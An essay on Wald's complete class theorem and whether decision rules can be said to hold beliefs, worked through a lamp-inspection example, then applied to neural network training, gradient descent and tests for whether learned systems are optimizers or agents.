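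Now take the point of an admissible rule. Any point below it, to its left, or both would be an improvement, so none of those points is achievable. The region of would-be improvements is convex too, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. (With three states it is a plane, and with more a hyperplane.) This line passes through the admissible point and has every achievable point on it or above it. Its equation has the form

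w₁ · (risk if good) + w₂ · (risk if bad) = constant

Neither weight can be negative, because the region of improvements extends down and left without limit and would otherwise cross the line. Dividing both weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the left side of the line's equation becomes an average risk. No achievable point has a lower average than the admissible one, so the rule is Bayes for the prior made up of those probabilities.

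The boundary of the achievable set has a corner at the cut-off of fewer than 3. On one side of the corner, the risk for a bad batch falls by about 7.55 for each unit of added risk for a good batch, and on the other side it falls by about 2.83. Any line through the corner with a slope between these two touches the set nowhere else. These lines correspond to prior probabilities of a bad batch from 11.7% to 26.1%, and the rule is Bayes for every prior in that range.

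In this example, the theorem excludes all but 27 of the roughly 67 million rules that do not randomize. The 27 admissible rules are cut-offs, ranging from withholding every batch to marketing every batch. No prior fits a rule that markets batches with ten defectives in the sample and withholds those with none. But some of the 27 are hardly sensible. Marketing every batch, even when all 25 lamps fail, is Bayes for someone who puts the chance of a bad batch below about one in 18 billion.

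### Why the general case needs limits

The result extends to some problems with infinitely many states. Kasy's (2026) lecture slides for *Foundations of machine learning* give a version that assumes the set of states is compact (closed and bounded, if the states are numbers), the achievable risks form a convex set, and every rule's risk varies continuously with the state. Without such conditions, an admissible rule may not be Bayes for any prior.

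Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, discuss the standard example. A statistician observes one number, X, from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which could be any real number, and must estimate the mean under squared-error loss. The obvious rule is to report X, which is admissible and has a risk of 1 whatever the mean is.

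But a statistician with a prior can do better on average by moving the estimate toward the values the prior favors. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation k, the Bayes rule multiplies X by k²/(k² + 1), and its average risk is also that fraction. For k = 10 the fraction is about 0.990. As k grows, the Bayes rule approaches the rule of reporting X, but the two are not equal for any finite k.

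Reporting X is therefore a limit of Bayes rules. Duanmu and Roy review proofs that every admissible rule is such a limit, under certain conditions on the loss and the data. However, some limits of Bayes rules are not admissible. Reporting the observations is still a limit of Bayes rules when a statistician estimates three or more means at once, but Charles Stein showed that another rule dominates it, so the statistician should not use it.

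The prior that would make reporting X optimal is uniform over the whole real line. Statisticians call this prior *improper* because its total is infinite rather than 1. Anyone who wants to infer beliefs from a rule must therefore accept that, in this very common case, the rule's "belief" cannot be expressed as a probability distribution.

### Demski's argument from consequences

Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, argues that the theorem gives Bayesian decision making a better foundation than more familiar arguments do, such as the Dutch book and the money pump. The Dutch book argument is that if someone's betting odds violate the axioms of probability, a bookie can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The money pump argument is that someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla, and vanilla to strawberry will keep paying to swap flavors.

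Demski objects that both arguments depend on hypothetical games. They may reveal an inconsistency in someone's attitudes, but a person who never meets the bookie loses nothing by it. The complete class theorem is about the decision the person actually faces. If there are finitely many states and their rule does not fit any prior, some other rule available to them would be at least as good in every state and better in at least one, so one can show them the mistake by offering them a better rule.

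Demski's example has two states. One act is worth 2 in both states, another is worth 1 and 10, and a third is worth 10 and 1. Neither of the other two acts dominates the first act, but a Bayesian would not choose the first act under any prior, because tossing a coin between the other two is worth 5.5 on average in either state.

Demski also tries to do without some of the theorem's assumptions. The usual version assumes that each observation has a known probability in each state, which is awkward in an argument for using probabilities at all. So he makes the observation part of the state. In the lamp example this gives 52 states, one for each pairing of a count from 0 to 25 with a good or bad batch.

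The theorem still holds, but in this example it no longer excludes any rule. After any count, marketing is better if the batch is good and withholding is better if it is bad, so no rule can dominate another, and all 67 million are now admissible. Even the perverse rule that markets only batches with many defectives fits a prior in which high counts tend to go with good batches. The binomial formula, which the manufacturer supplied, ruled it out before.

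The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more vivid version of this worry when he discussed Demski's argument in 2022. Stabbing a pencil into your eye when you sit down at your desk is admissible if one of the possible worlds contains gods who would reward you maximally for it. Almost any policy is admissible if the set of possible worlds includes enough strange ones. Carlsmith also noted that the argument assumes a good deal, including that utilities are numerical and that they should be averaged when a policy randomizes.

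He also argues that the theorem gives people who already have probabilities no reason to act on them. Imagine a farmer who values only apples. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a weird farm, planting apples yields none and planting carrots yields five apples. A farmer who is 99% sure that the farm is normal should expect 9.9 apples from planting apples and 0.05 from planting carrots. But planting carrots is still admissible, because nothing else does as well on the weird farm. The theorem guarantees only that some prior would justify planting carrots, and that prior need not be the farmer's own.

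Carlsmith still counted the theorem in favor of maximizing expected utility, because it is hard to defend wasting value and the requirement not to waste it excludes many policies in small examples. Kasy likewise finds the theorem more convincing than arguments from axioms about preferences. They seem right that it gives a person some reason to choose among Bayes rules. However, this is advice for whoever compares rules, and it doesn't show that the chosen rule has the beliefs of a Bayesian.

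### The policy of always predicting zero

Demski originally claimed that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for a *non-dogmatic* prior, one that gives every state a positive probability. A commenter gave a counterexample in which someone must state a probability p that a coin will land heads. The loss is (1 − p)² if it lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Always answering 0 is admissible, since any other answer has a higher loss if the coin lands tails. But the answer with the lowest average loss is the prior probability of heads, so answering 0 is Bayes only for a dogmatic prior that gives heads probability 0.

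Demski agreed and edited the post. In the last step of the proof, he had wrongly assumed that both weights in the equation of the separating line are positive. If the line is vertical or horizontal, one of them is zero. For the policy of always answering 0, the only separating line puts all the weight on tails.

So the objection refutes the stronger claim but not the theorem, because always answering 0 is a Bayes rule for a dogmatic prior. The objection also depends on having infinitely many possible answers. If the forecaster has to answer in whole percentages, 0 is the best answer for anyone who puts the chance of heads below half a percent, so always answering 0 is a Bayes rule for many non-dogmatic priors too. Demski suspected that his original claim might hold for finitely many acts, and Rougier's version of the theorem confirms this. (Rougier rules out zero weights on the grounds that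 the slightest reduction in any one risk would leave the achievable set, but this reason is insufficient, since the same is true of the forecaster who always answers 0.) Demski's edited statement errs in the other direction by making every Bayes rule admissible, whatever the prior, and the manufacturer who ignores the replacement offer is a counterexample.

In a related example from Duanmu and Roy, an admissible rule is not Bayes under any prior, even a dogmatic one. A statistician sees one coin toss and estimates the coin's probability of heads, which may be any number greater than 0 and up to 1, under squared-error loss. Always estimating 0 is admissible, because no other rule does as well when the true probability is extremely small. But the Bayes estimate is an average of positive numbers, so it is never 0.

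Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, recover the stronger claim by extending the number system to include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that a rule is admissible exactly when it has the lowest average risk of all ordinary rules under some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. This holds without the usual conditions on states and losses. If the probability of heads in the commenter's example is an infinitesimal ε, answering 0 has an average loss of ε, while any ordinary answer p above 0 has a larger average loss of roughly p².

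The theorem makes inferring beliefs from rules look less secure. A forecaster who always answers 0 may be certain of tails or regard heads as infinitesimally probable. A digital display stuck at 0 also implements an admissible policy.

### One rule with many beliefs and losses

Suppose a sorting machine markets a batch if fewer than 3 of the 25 lamps are defective, and someone says it behaves as if it had certain beliefs and wanted to avoid certain losses. One can ask which beliefs and losses these are. Let q be the prior probability of a bad batch, and let c be the loss from marketing a bad batch divided by the loss from withholding a good one. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* derives the Bayes rule for any choice between two acts of this sort. The rule depends only on how the posterior odds compare with the ratio of the losses. Marketing is better if c times the posterior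 odds of a bad batch is less than 1.

The posterior odds are the prior odds, q/(1 − q), multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Two defectives are about 1.417 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one, and three are about 3.777 times as probable. Marketing after two defectives therefore requires cq/(1 − q) to be at most 1/1.417, or 0.706. Withholding after three requires it to be at least 1/3.777, or 0.265. The rule is Bayes whenever

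0.265 ≤ cq/(1 − q) ≤ 0.706

Very different combinations of q and c satisfy this condition. In each row below, cq/(1 − q) is 0.5:

| Prior probability of a bad batch (q) | Relative cost of marketing one (c) | Probability that it is bad after 2 defectives | After 3 defectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 2 | 26% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 59% | 79% |
| 90% | 0.056 | 93% | 97% |

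A manufacturer described by any of these rows would market after two defectives and withhold after three. The manufacturer in the top row withholds a batch that is almost certainly good, because a bad one would be a disaster. The manufacturer in the bottom row markets a batch that is almost certainly bad, because hardly anything depends on the decision. Both would give the inspector the same card, and the inspector could not tell from it which of them wrote it.

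In any decision problem, as with the lamps, one can multiply all the losses in a state by a positive number, divide the prior probability of that state by the same number, and rescale the prior to add up to 1 without changing the Bayes rules. This is because average risk depends only on the products of prior probabilities and losses. Even if the prior is known, one may not be able to infer the losses from the rule. Rougier notes that when the task is to estimate several quantities, the Bayes estimate is the same for an uncountably large class of squared-error losses that weight the errors differently. He remarks that one may find this either the most attractive or the most disturbing feature of the estimate.

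Outside information can narrow the range. If the manufacturer's accounts show that c is 2, then q must lie between 11.7% and 26.1%. But the accounts describe the manufacturer's losses, so using them to infer the machine's beliefs requires assuming that the machine has the same losses.

One could also give the manufacturers a second decision. After two defectives, each would guess whether the batch is good or bad and win a small prize for being right. If the prize is worth the same to them whether the batch is good or bad, the one with q = 20% and c = 2 will guess that it is good, and the one with q = 50% and c = 0.5 will guess that it is bad. The machine cannot guess, because its rule only assigns an action to each of the 26 possible counts.

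It isn't clear that the weights are beliefs. Demski points out that he never used the idea of an uncertain agent in the proof. If we replace the states with people and the risks with how badly each person fares, the same theorem assigns a weight to each person's interests. Kasy draws the same parallel with welfare economics. In the lamp example, the factory's owners might bear the loss from withheld good batches, and its customers the loss from bad ones. A q of 20% could then be the weight that the manufacturer gives to customers, and have nothing to do with how common bad batches are.

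### The same acts from a lookup table

The theorem constrains which act follows which observation, but not how anyone or anything produces the act. A clerk could apply Bayes's theorem to each count and compare the two expected losses. An inspector could look up the count on a card with 26 lines. A machine could have a catch that trips on the third defective lamp. All three carry out the same function, so the theorem applies to each, but only the clerk calculates anything about good and bad batches.

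The difference appears when the losses change. If a new law makes it costlier to market a bad batch, the clerk will switch to a stricter cut-off once the cost is high enough, while the card and the catch will go on as before. A system is goal-directed, in the relevant sense, if it acts as it does because of the outcomes its acts lead to, and would act differently if they led to different outcomes. The clerk may meet this condition, but the card does not, even though its record matches the clerk's up to the day of the change.

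Another commenter on Demski's post made a similar point about bargaining. In John Nash's solution, two parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over no agreement. This outcome also maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, but the parties did not find it by maximizing that sum. The commenter called the weighted sum a rationalization and thought the same criticism applied to Bayesianism. Demski largely agreed.

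The minimax manufacturer is an example of this within Wald's own theory. Kasy notes that the least favorable prior rationalizes a minimax choice. An observer who inferred beliefs from the manufacturer's rule would therefore conclude that the manufacturer saw a 48.5% chance of a bad batch, even though the manufacturer had adopted the minimax criterion to avoid using a prior.

### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that these objections rest on too strict a standard for having beliefs and desires. In his account, we take the *intentional stance* toward a system when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when they expect it to protect its queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its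 behavior reliably and in enough detail, and there is no further question about whether it really has them.

If Dennett is right, the complete class theorem looks like strong support for calling rules agents, since it guarantees a Bayesian description for every admissible rule in a finite problem. He also answered the underdetermination by accepting that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict someone's behavior equally well, with no deeper fact to settle which set is correct. After all, we attribute beliefs to other people from what they do, without examining their brains, and their behavior never fully determines which beliefs we should attribute.

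This is a good reply to anyone who insists on finding a prior written down somewhere inside the system. It is less convincing for the lamp rule, for a reason Dennett could accept. The intentional stance is useful when it lets us predict something that would otherwise be hard to predict, such as a chess computer's next move, which few people could forecast from its circuits. But we can already predict everything the sorting machine will do from the rule "market if fewer than 3 are defective". Our predictions don't improve if we add that the machine thinks a batch has a 20% chance of being bad and dislikes marketing a bad batch twice as much as withholding a good one.

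Attributing beliefs and aims to the machine also makes some predictions worse. An observer who attributes q = 20% and c = 2 to the manufacturer can predict that the manufacturer will change the cut-off when c rises to 10. An observer who attributes the same values to the machine would wrongly predict the same change. By Dennett's standard of predictive success, the manufacturer is therefore a much better candidate for having beliefs and aims than the machine. The theorem guarantees a Bayesian description only for the observations in the rule's domain, whereas the intentional stance is most useful when it carries over to new situations.

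Suppose the rule's domain were enlarged to include c, with a separate column on the card for each possible value, so that the inspector looks up today's cost as well as the count. The inspector would then switch cut-offs exactly when the manufacturer would. A follower of Dennett should find this card a somewhat better candidate for agent than the old one, but someone moved by the lookup-table objection will say it is only a bigger table.

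In practice, tables soon become too large to build. A card that covered ten quantities with 26 possible values each would need about 141 trillion entries. Any device of reasonable size that gave good answers across that range would have to compute many of them from something more compact. Its success would therefore be some evidence about how it produces its acts, unlike the success of a 26-line card. But that evidence would come from the device's size and the range of situations it handles, neither of which is a factor in the complete class theorem.

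## How training a network repeats Wald's problem at two levels

A neural network is a compact function that gives useful outputs over an enormous range of inputs. Its adjustable numbers, called *weights*, determine the output for each input. Large networks have too many weights to set by hand, so developers use a *learning algorithm*, a procedure that takes training data and returns a network with its weights set. The trained network is a decision rule in Wald's sense because it assigns an output to every possible input. The learning algorithm is also a decision rule, with the training data as its observation and the choice of network as its act, so Wald's scheme applies twice.

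Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, imagines a conservation project that counts the seabass swimming past an underwater camera. The conservationists reduce each picture to two numbers, the size of the main object and the brightness, and label a few days' worth of pictures by hand as seabass or not. A learning algorithm takes the labeled pictures and returns a classifier, a function from the two numbers to a label. The classifier then labels new pictures. In Wald's terms, there are two decision problems:

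| | Outer level | Inner level |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The training set | One input |
| Act | The choice of a network | One output |
| Decision rule | The learning algorithm | The trained network |
| In the seabass project | Labeled pictures lead to a classifier | A new picture leads to a label |

The network is therefore an act in one problem and a rule in the other. Current research applies Wald's concepts to both kinds of rule. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats methods of estimation as decision rules and compares them by their worst-case risk. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) defines the risk of a predictor, a function from inputs to numbers, as its expected squared error. Test-time training adjusts a network's weights while people are using it, so the two levels are less distinct than when training ends before use begins.

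### Empirical risk minimization

The conservationists would like the classifier with the lowest risk, which here is the probability of mislabeling a new picture. They cannot calculate this risk because they don't know the distribution that new pictures come from, but they can calculate the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the training examples. *Empirical risk minimization* means choosing, from some class of candidate functions, a function with the lowest empirical risk.

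The justification assumes that the training pictures and the new pictures are independent draws from the same distribution. If the class of candidates is not too flexible, a large enough sample will probably give every candidate a training error close to its true risk. Suppose the two differ by at most 5 percentage points for every candidate, and the best candidate mislabels 10% of new pictures. Its training error is then at most 15%, so the lowest training error among the candidates is also at most 15%. The candidate with that lowest error therefore mislabels at most 20% of new pictures.

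This argument fails if the class is too flexible. A class that contains a function for every possible labeling of the training pictures always includes one with no training errors, even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin. That function's perfect score is no evidence of how it will label the next picture.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee, like the 5% error rate of the lamp inspector's sequential test, applies to the procedure and not to any one result. Sterkenburg notes that we need a further argument, such as Neyman's, to conclude that a particular classifier with low training error probably has low risk.

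### A fit by gradient descent

Empirical risk minimization specifies what to look for but not how to find it. The usual method for neural networks is *gradient descent*. It starts with some setting of the weights, calculates the slope of the loss there, moves the weights a short way downhill, and repeats. With a single weight w, each step is

new w = w − η · L′(w)

where L′(w) is the slope of the loss and η, the *learning rate*, controls the size of the step.

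Take the smallest possible network, y = wx, and two training points, (1, 2) and (2, 3). Let the loss be half the summed squared error:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²]

Its slope is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 3), or 5w − 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is w − 0.1(5w − 8), which simplifies to 0.5w + 0.8. Starting from w = 0, the run goes as follows:

| Steps taken | w | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
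| 0 | 0 | −8 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Limit | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each step halves the distance to 1.6. The loss never reaches zero, because no line through the origin passes through both points.

Now suppose the developer freezes w at 1.6 and enters the input 3. The network multiplies the two numbers and returns 4.8. This calculation doesn't use a loss, and nobody could compute one yet because nobody has supplied the correct answer for 3. If that answer later turns out to be 6, the network will still return 4.8 the next time someone enters a 3. The calculation doesn't use the training points either, so a user needs only the value of w to run the network on a new input.

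The network also does this multiplication during training. At w = 0.8 its outputs for the two training inputs are 0.8 and 1.6. The learning algorithm subtracts the correct answers, 2 and 3, and uses the differences to calculate the slope. Training therefore includes both executing the current rule many times and updating it based on the loss. The developer can also use the loss to compare finished fits, for example to decide between 1.4 and 1.6. Executing the rule the developer keeps doesn't involve the loss, so changing the loss would change the output for the input 3 only if someone trained the network again.

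### Comparing learning algorithms before the data are in

A learning algorithm has its own risk, which is its expected loss over the training sets it might receive. In the example, suppose that y is really x plus or minus 1, with each sign equally likely at each point. There are then four equally likely training sets for the inputs 1 and 2, including the one above. Gradient descent approaches 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 or 0.4, depending on which one it receives. For the input 3, the resulting networks return 4.8, 3.6, 2.4 or 1.2, while the true line gives 3. The average squared distance from 3 is 1.80.

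The developer could also stop the run early. Stopping after three steps always leaves a higher loss on the training set than running to the limit does. But it can have a lower risk, because it keeps w closer to zero and so makes the result less sensitive to noise. If the true line is steeper, the same pull toward zero does more harm:

| Learning algorithm | Risk if y = x ± 1 | Risk if y = 2x ± 1 |
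|---|---|---|
| Stop after two steps | 1.58 | 3.26 |
| Stop after three steps | 1.52 | 1.94 |
| Run to the limit | 1.80 | 1.80 |

If these are the only two states, stopping after two steps is inadmissible. The developer must then choose between the other two algorithms, as the manufacturer chose between cut-offs for lamps, and the lowest training loss does not determine which one to choose.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (OOS means "out-of-sample"), want researchers to evaluate learning algorithms in this way. Researchers usually score the trained network on data not used in training. In K-fold cross-validation, for example, they divide their data into K parts, train K times on all but one part, and score each result on the part they left out. Dominitz and Manski object that this measures performance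 on pieces of the one sample the researchers have. They would average performance over all possible training samples and repeat the calculation for every state, which they define as a pair made up of a population that might have produced the data and a population to which someone might apply the predictions.

They favor *minimax regret*, a criterion Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of an act is its loss minus the loss of the best act in the same state. In the example, returning the true line's value would have zero loss in either state, so regret equals risk. The largest regret is 1.94 for stopping after three steps and 1.80 for running to the limit, so a developer who follows this criterion would run to the limit.

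Dominitz and Manski's kind of evaluation is difficult to compute. They discuss a study of heart-attack testing that used almost 250,000 emergency room visits and over 16,000 variables per patient, and they concede that nobody can yet carry out their evaluation on that scale. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that machine learning had produced breakthroughs that were unimaginable 15 years earlier. They replied that the breakthroughs came from more data, faster hardware and new methods, not from the way researchers test the results. This seems too dismissive, because researchers found out which new methods worked largely by testing them. But a good score on one population is weak evidence about a very different one, and the reviewer's examples don't change that.

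Their medical examples also raise a doubt about the two-level description. A clinician has training data and a patient, and needs one decision. Dominitz and Manski treat the whole procedure as a single function from training samples to treatments for a patient with given characteristics, with the trained model as only an intermediate step. One could do the same with the line. For training inputs 1 and 2, with answers y₁ and y₂, the output for 3 is 3(y₁ + 2y₂)/5, a formula that doesn't include w. The two levels are therefore optional in Wald's theory, but they are still a natural way to describe a network that one company trains once and millions of people then use without the training data.

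### Scores that exist only on average

At the inner level too, the loss applies to a rule's whole record more than to any single output. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) makes this point about an old puzzle in psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reported that simple statistical formulas predicted people's behavior at least as well as expert clinicians, and later studies found the same. In one review of 136 comparisons, the formulas were clearly better in 46%, the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two were close in the rest.

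Recht's explanation is that everyone had agreed to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose that 100 parolees have files containing the same information, and that 30 of them will reoffend. A rule that uses only the files must make the same prediction for all 100. The best prediction for each is 0.3 if the score is the squared error, and "no" if the score is the number of correct yes-or-no answers, even though "no" is wrong 30 times. The best rule optimizes the average one term at a time, with one term for each type of file, as in the proof that a Bayesian chooses the same acts whether they decide before or after seeing the data. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, because the choice of metric determines which rule is best.

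Meehl considered the objection that a clinician can notice exceptions. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and only the clinician knows it. Meehl accepted that the clinician may be right about Glotz, but proposed counting how often the clinician's exceptions turn out to be correct. This treats noticing exceptions as another rule with an average score.

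Calculating such an average requires collecting many predictions and comparing them with what happened, which a network does not do when it returns one output. The parolee bears the consequences of a single prediction, and Recht notes that people in this position care more about their own case than about the average. The person with the most at stake in an output may have had no influence on the score that determined it.

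### Whether a fixed function disqualifies the network

One might conclude that the training process is the real agent, or at least the "true optimizer". On this view, training responds to the loss, while a trained network is only a fixed function, like the inspector's card.

Alex Turner's post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* supports part of this. In reinforcement learning (RL), an algorithm adjusts a network according to numerical rewards for its outputs, and textbooks call the result an "agent". Turner prefers the neutral word "policy", because what remains after training is a mapping from observations to probabilities of outputs. He says that calling it an agent before anyone knows how it works is like a detective calling a suspect "criminal". He does not rule out that a policy can be an agent. A reviewer of the post argued that there is a much stronger case for calling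 the learning algorithm, including the training procedure, an agent, because it learns about an environment, produces a plan in the form of a policy, and carries out the plan when someone runs the policy.

The reviewer's argument is about what training does, and it has some force. The argument from fixedness does not, because a learning algorithm is a fixed function too. Sterkenburg defines it as one. In the worked example with inputs 1 and 2, three steps from w = 0 always give

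w = 0.175(y₁ + 2y₂)

which for the answers 2 and 3 is 1.4. Training a large network usually involves random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights, but a program generates these from a starting number, the *seed*. With the same data, code and seed, training returns the same weights, apart from small differences in how machines round their arithmetic. If the random numbers came from a physical source instead, the learning algorithm would be a randomized rule. A network that draws its outputs at random is also a randomized rule, so this would not separate the two.

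If a fixed function can't be an agent, then the learning algorithm isn't one either, and the next candidates are the developers who chose it. Sometimes another program made part of that choice. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a program a meta-optimizer and gives the example of a system that tunes gradient descent. That program is also a fixed function that someone chose. The developers may be no different, if physics and their past experience determine what they choose. Since this argument might leave no agents at all, it is a poor reason to call the training process the agent rather than the network.

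A better reason is that training compares candidates by their loss and a plain network does not. Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Learning algorithms meet this definition, but image classifiers in general do not, even though optimization produces them. Hubinger and colleagues compare them to a bottle cap, which does no searching itself but holds water in because a human designer searched for something that would.

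By this criterion, whether a learning algorithm is an optimizer depends on how it computes its result, not on which function it computes. Multiplying y₁ + 2y₂ by 0.175 gives the same weight as three steps of gradient descent, but without calculating any slopes. The criterion must apply to networks in the same way. If a network searched through possible plans and scored them, it would be an optimizer even if its weights were fixed. The reply therefore distinguishes training only from networks that do no such search.

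People also disagree about whether gradient descent compares anything. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* distinguishes between behavior that results from selection and behavior guided by predictions, and lists gradient descent as selection. A commenter objected that selection needs a varied population from which some members survive, whereas gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that gradient descent in effect selects among all the small steps available from the current weights, using the slope to rank them. In the worked example, the slope of −8 at w = 0 implies that slightly larger weights have a lower loss than slightly smaller ones. The algorithm therefore compares weights, but only nearby ones, and it never calculates the loss at 0.8 to check that it is lower than the loss at 0.

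Demski's *Selection vs Control* also counts this as selection. He says a selection process can try out candidates, get feedback on them and output one at the end, while a controller, such as a missile's guidance system, gets only one path through the world. He includes stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from random samples of the data, even though its feedback is imperfect. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives natural selection, Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent as special cases of one equation, in which a change equals a force times a scaling factor, plus terms for bias and noise. The first step in the example fits this equation with a force of 8, a scaling factor of 0.1, and no bias or noise. The shared equation supports using the word "selecting" for training, though it does not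 make the processes alike in every respect.

### Optimizing without foresight

An optimizer need not be an agent. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* describes a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the program's current estimate mid-run, it will still converge to the right answer. The line fit behaves the same way. If someone changes w from 1.4 to −10, the next values are −4.2, −1.3 and 0.15, and the run continues toward 1.6. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as anything that tends toward a small set of end states despite such disturbances. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which Flint does not regard as a goal-directed agent.

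Gradient descent also takes each step without anticipating the result, so it can continue where a person who could see one step ahead would stop. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, notes that gradient descent oscillates on a quadratic loss, such as the one in the example, if the curvature is too high for the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.4, w alternates between 0 and 3.2 forever. With 0.5, w goes from 0 to 4, then −2, then 7, and the loss rises from 6.5 to 14.5, 32.5 and 73.

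A goal-directed system would act differently if its acts led to different outcomes, and this test can be applied to a single step of gradient descent. Suppose different training data had given the loss 40(w − 0.1)². Its slope at w = 0 is also −8, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step again moves w to 0.8. The step is the same even though it reduces the loss from 6.5 to 1.7 with the original data and raises it from 0.4 to 19.6 with the new data.

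A complete run does better on this test. If the lowest loss were at w = 2, a run with a suitable learning rate would end near 2. Demski considers plants "relatively agentic" even though they have no explicit target, and thinks systems start to resemble agents before they contain any explicit search. Someone who agrees could say that low training loss is the goal of a gradient descent run, roughly as a temperature is the goal of a thermostat.

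But the training run responds to no other outcome. Suppose a pharmacist is going to use the fitted line to set doses, and an output of 4.8 would be fatal. Training on the same points would still produce the same line, because nothing in the calculation represents the pharmacist or the fact that anyone will use the line. According to *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, outer optimization processes select by the actual consequences of what they try, and do not model the expected consequences of things they have not yet tried. For gradient descent on a fixed training set, those actual consequences are only errors on the training examples.

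### The developers as the statistician

The developers can ask what will happen when the pharmacist uses the line. They can also work out beforehand that a learning rate of η = 0.5 will fail, because each step multiplies the distance from 1.6 by 1 − 5η = −1.5. *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* argues that the agents who pursue high reward in reinforcement learning are the researchers who design and test the methods. A trained policy, when run, does not necessarily act to maximize its reward. The researchers want methods that produce capable systems for many tasks. If they cared only about the score, a programmer could write a bot by hand to beat a particular Atari game.

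Training a network fits Wald's outer problem well. The developers compare learning algorithms and adopt one, and the algorithm then maps whatever training set it receives to an act, which is the network. Sterkenburg similarly writes that we choose the class of candidate functions and "delegate" the rest to the learning algorithm. In the worked example, the developer chose the form y = wx, the squared error, the starting point, the learning rate and when to stop. The learning algorithm has the role that the inspector and the card had in the lamp factory.

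The statistician is harder to identify at the inner level, where the candidates are networks and the learning algorithm does nearly all the comparing. Developers may look at a few finished networks and keep the best, but they never examine the countless settings of the weights that training passes over. They also know much less about their rule than the lamp manufacturer, who could list what a cut-off would do for all 26 counts. Dominitz and Manski quote a 2021 report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which found that large general-purpose models were about to be widely used without a clear understanding of how they work or when they fail.

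Neither fact disqualifies the developers. Suppose the lamp manufacturer had a computer calculate the average risk of all 67 million rules and print the best one. The computer would have done all the comparing, and the manufacturer might not understand the result. But the manufacturer would still have decided how much worse it is to market a bad batch than to withhold a good one, and would have chosen to use the printed rule. Most people would hold the manufacturer responsible for the lamps marketed under that rule. Developers who choose a loss and release the trained network are in much the same position, although a manufacturer who can read the printed rule is more likely to notice a mistake before the first batch goes out.

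## Whether a fixed function can do the choosing itself

The lamp inspector's card and the line y = 1.6x are both fixed functions, and neither compares options when someone uses it. But a fixed function can take in much more than a count of lamps or a single number. A network might do some of the choosing after its weights have stopped changing if its input includes information about what the acts now lead to, or if it works by weighing options.

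### A causal test for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test that does not assume in advance who the decision maker is. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions now had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit counts as an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not count, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

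Their main example is a mouse in the middle square of three. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The mouse heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips into the opposite one. If it heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

To run the test, an experimenter lists the variables, which here are the direction the mouse chooses, the square it reaches and whether it gets cheese. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which is how the variables before it determine its value. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes the other mechanisms one at a time, lets the mouse learn about each change, and sees whether its decision rule changes too.

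| Chance of reaching the chosen square | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse heads left | If it heads right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that is trying to get the cheese will head right in the first setting and left in the other two. The experimenter must then check that it switches direction because of where its choice leads. Suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever direction it picks. If the mouse still changes direction whenever the experimenter moves the cheese, something other than the consequences of its choice must explain the change.

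To separate the mouse's goal from its means, the experimenter also hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops reacting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, so a real mouse could fail the test because it learns slowly. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter lists. If they leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

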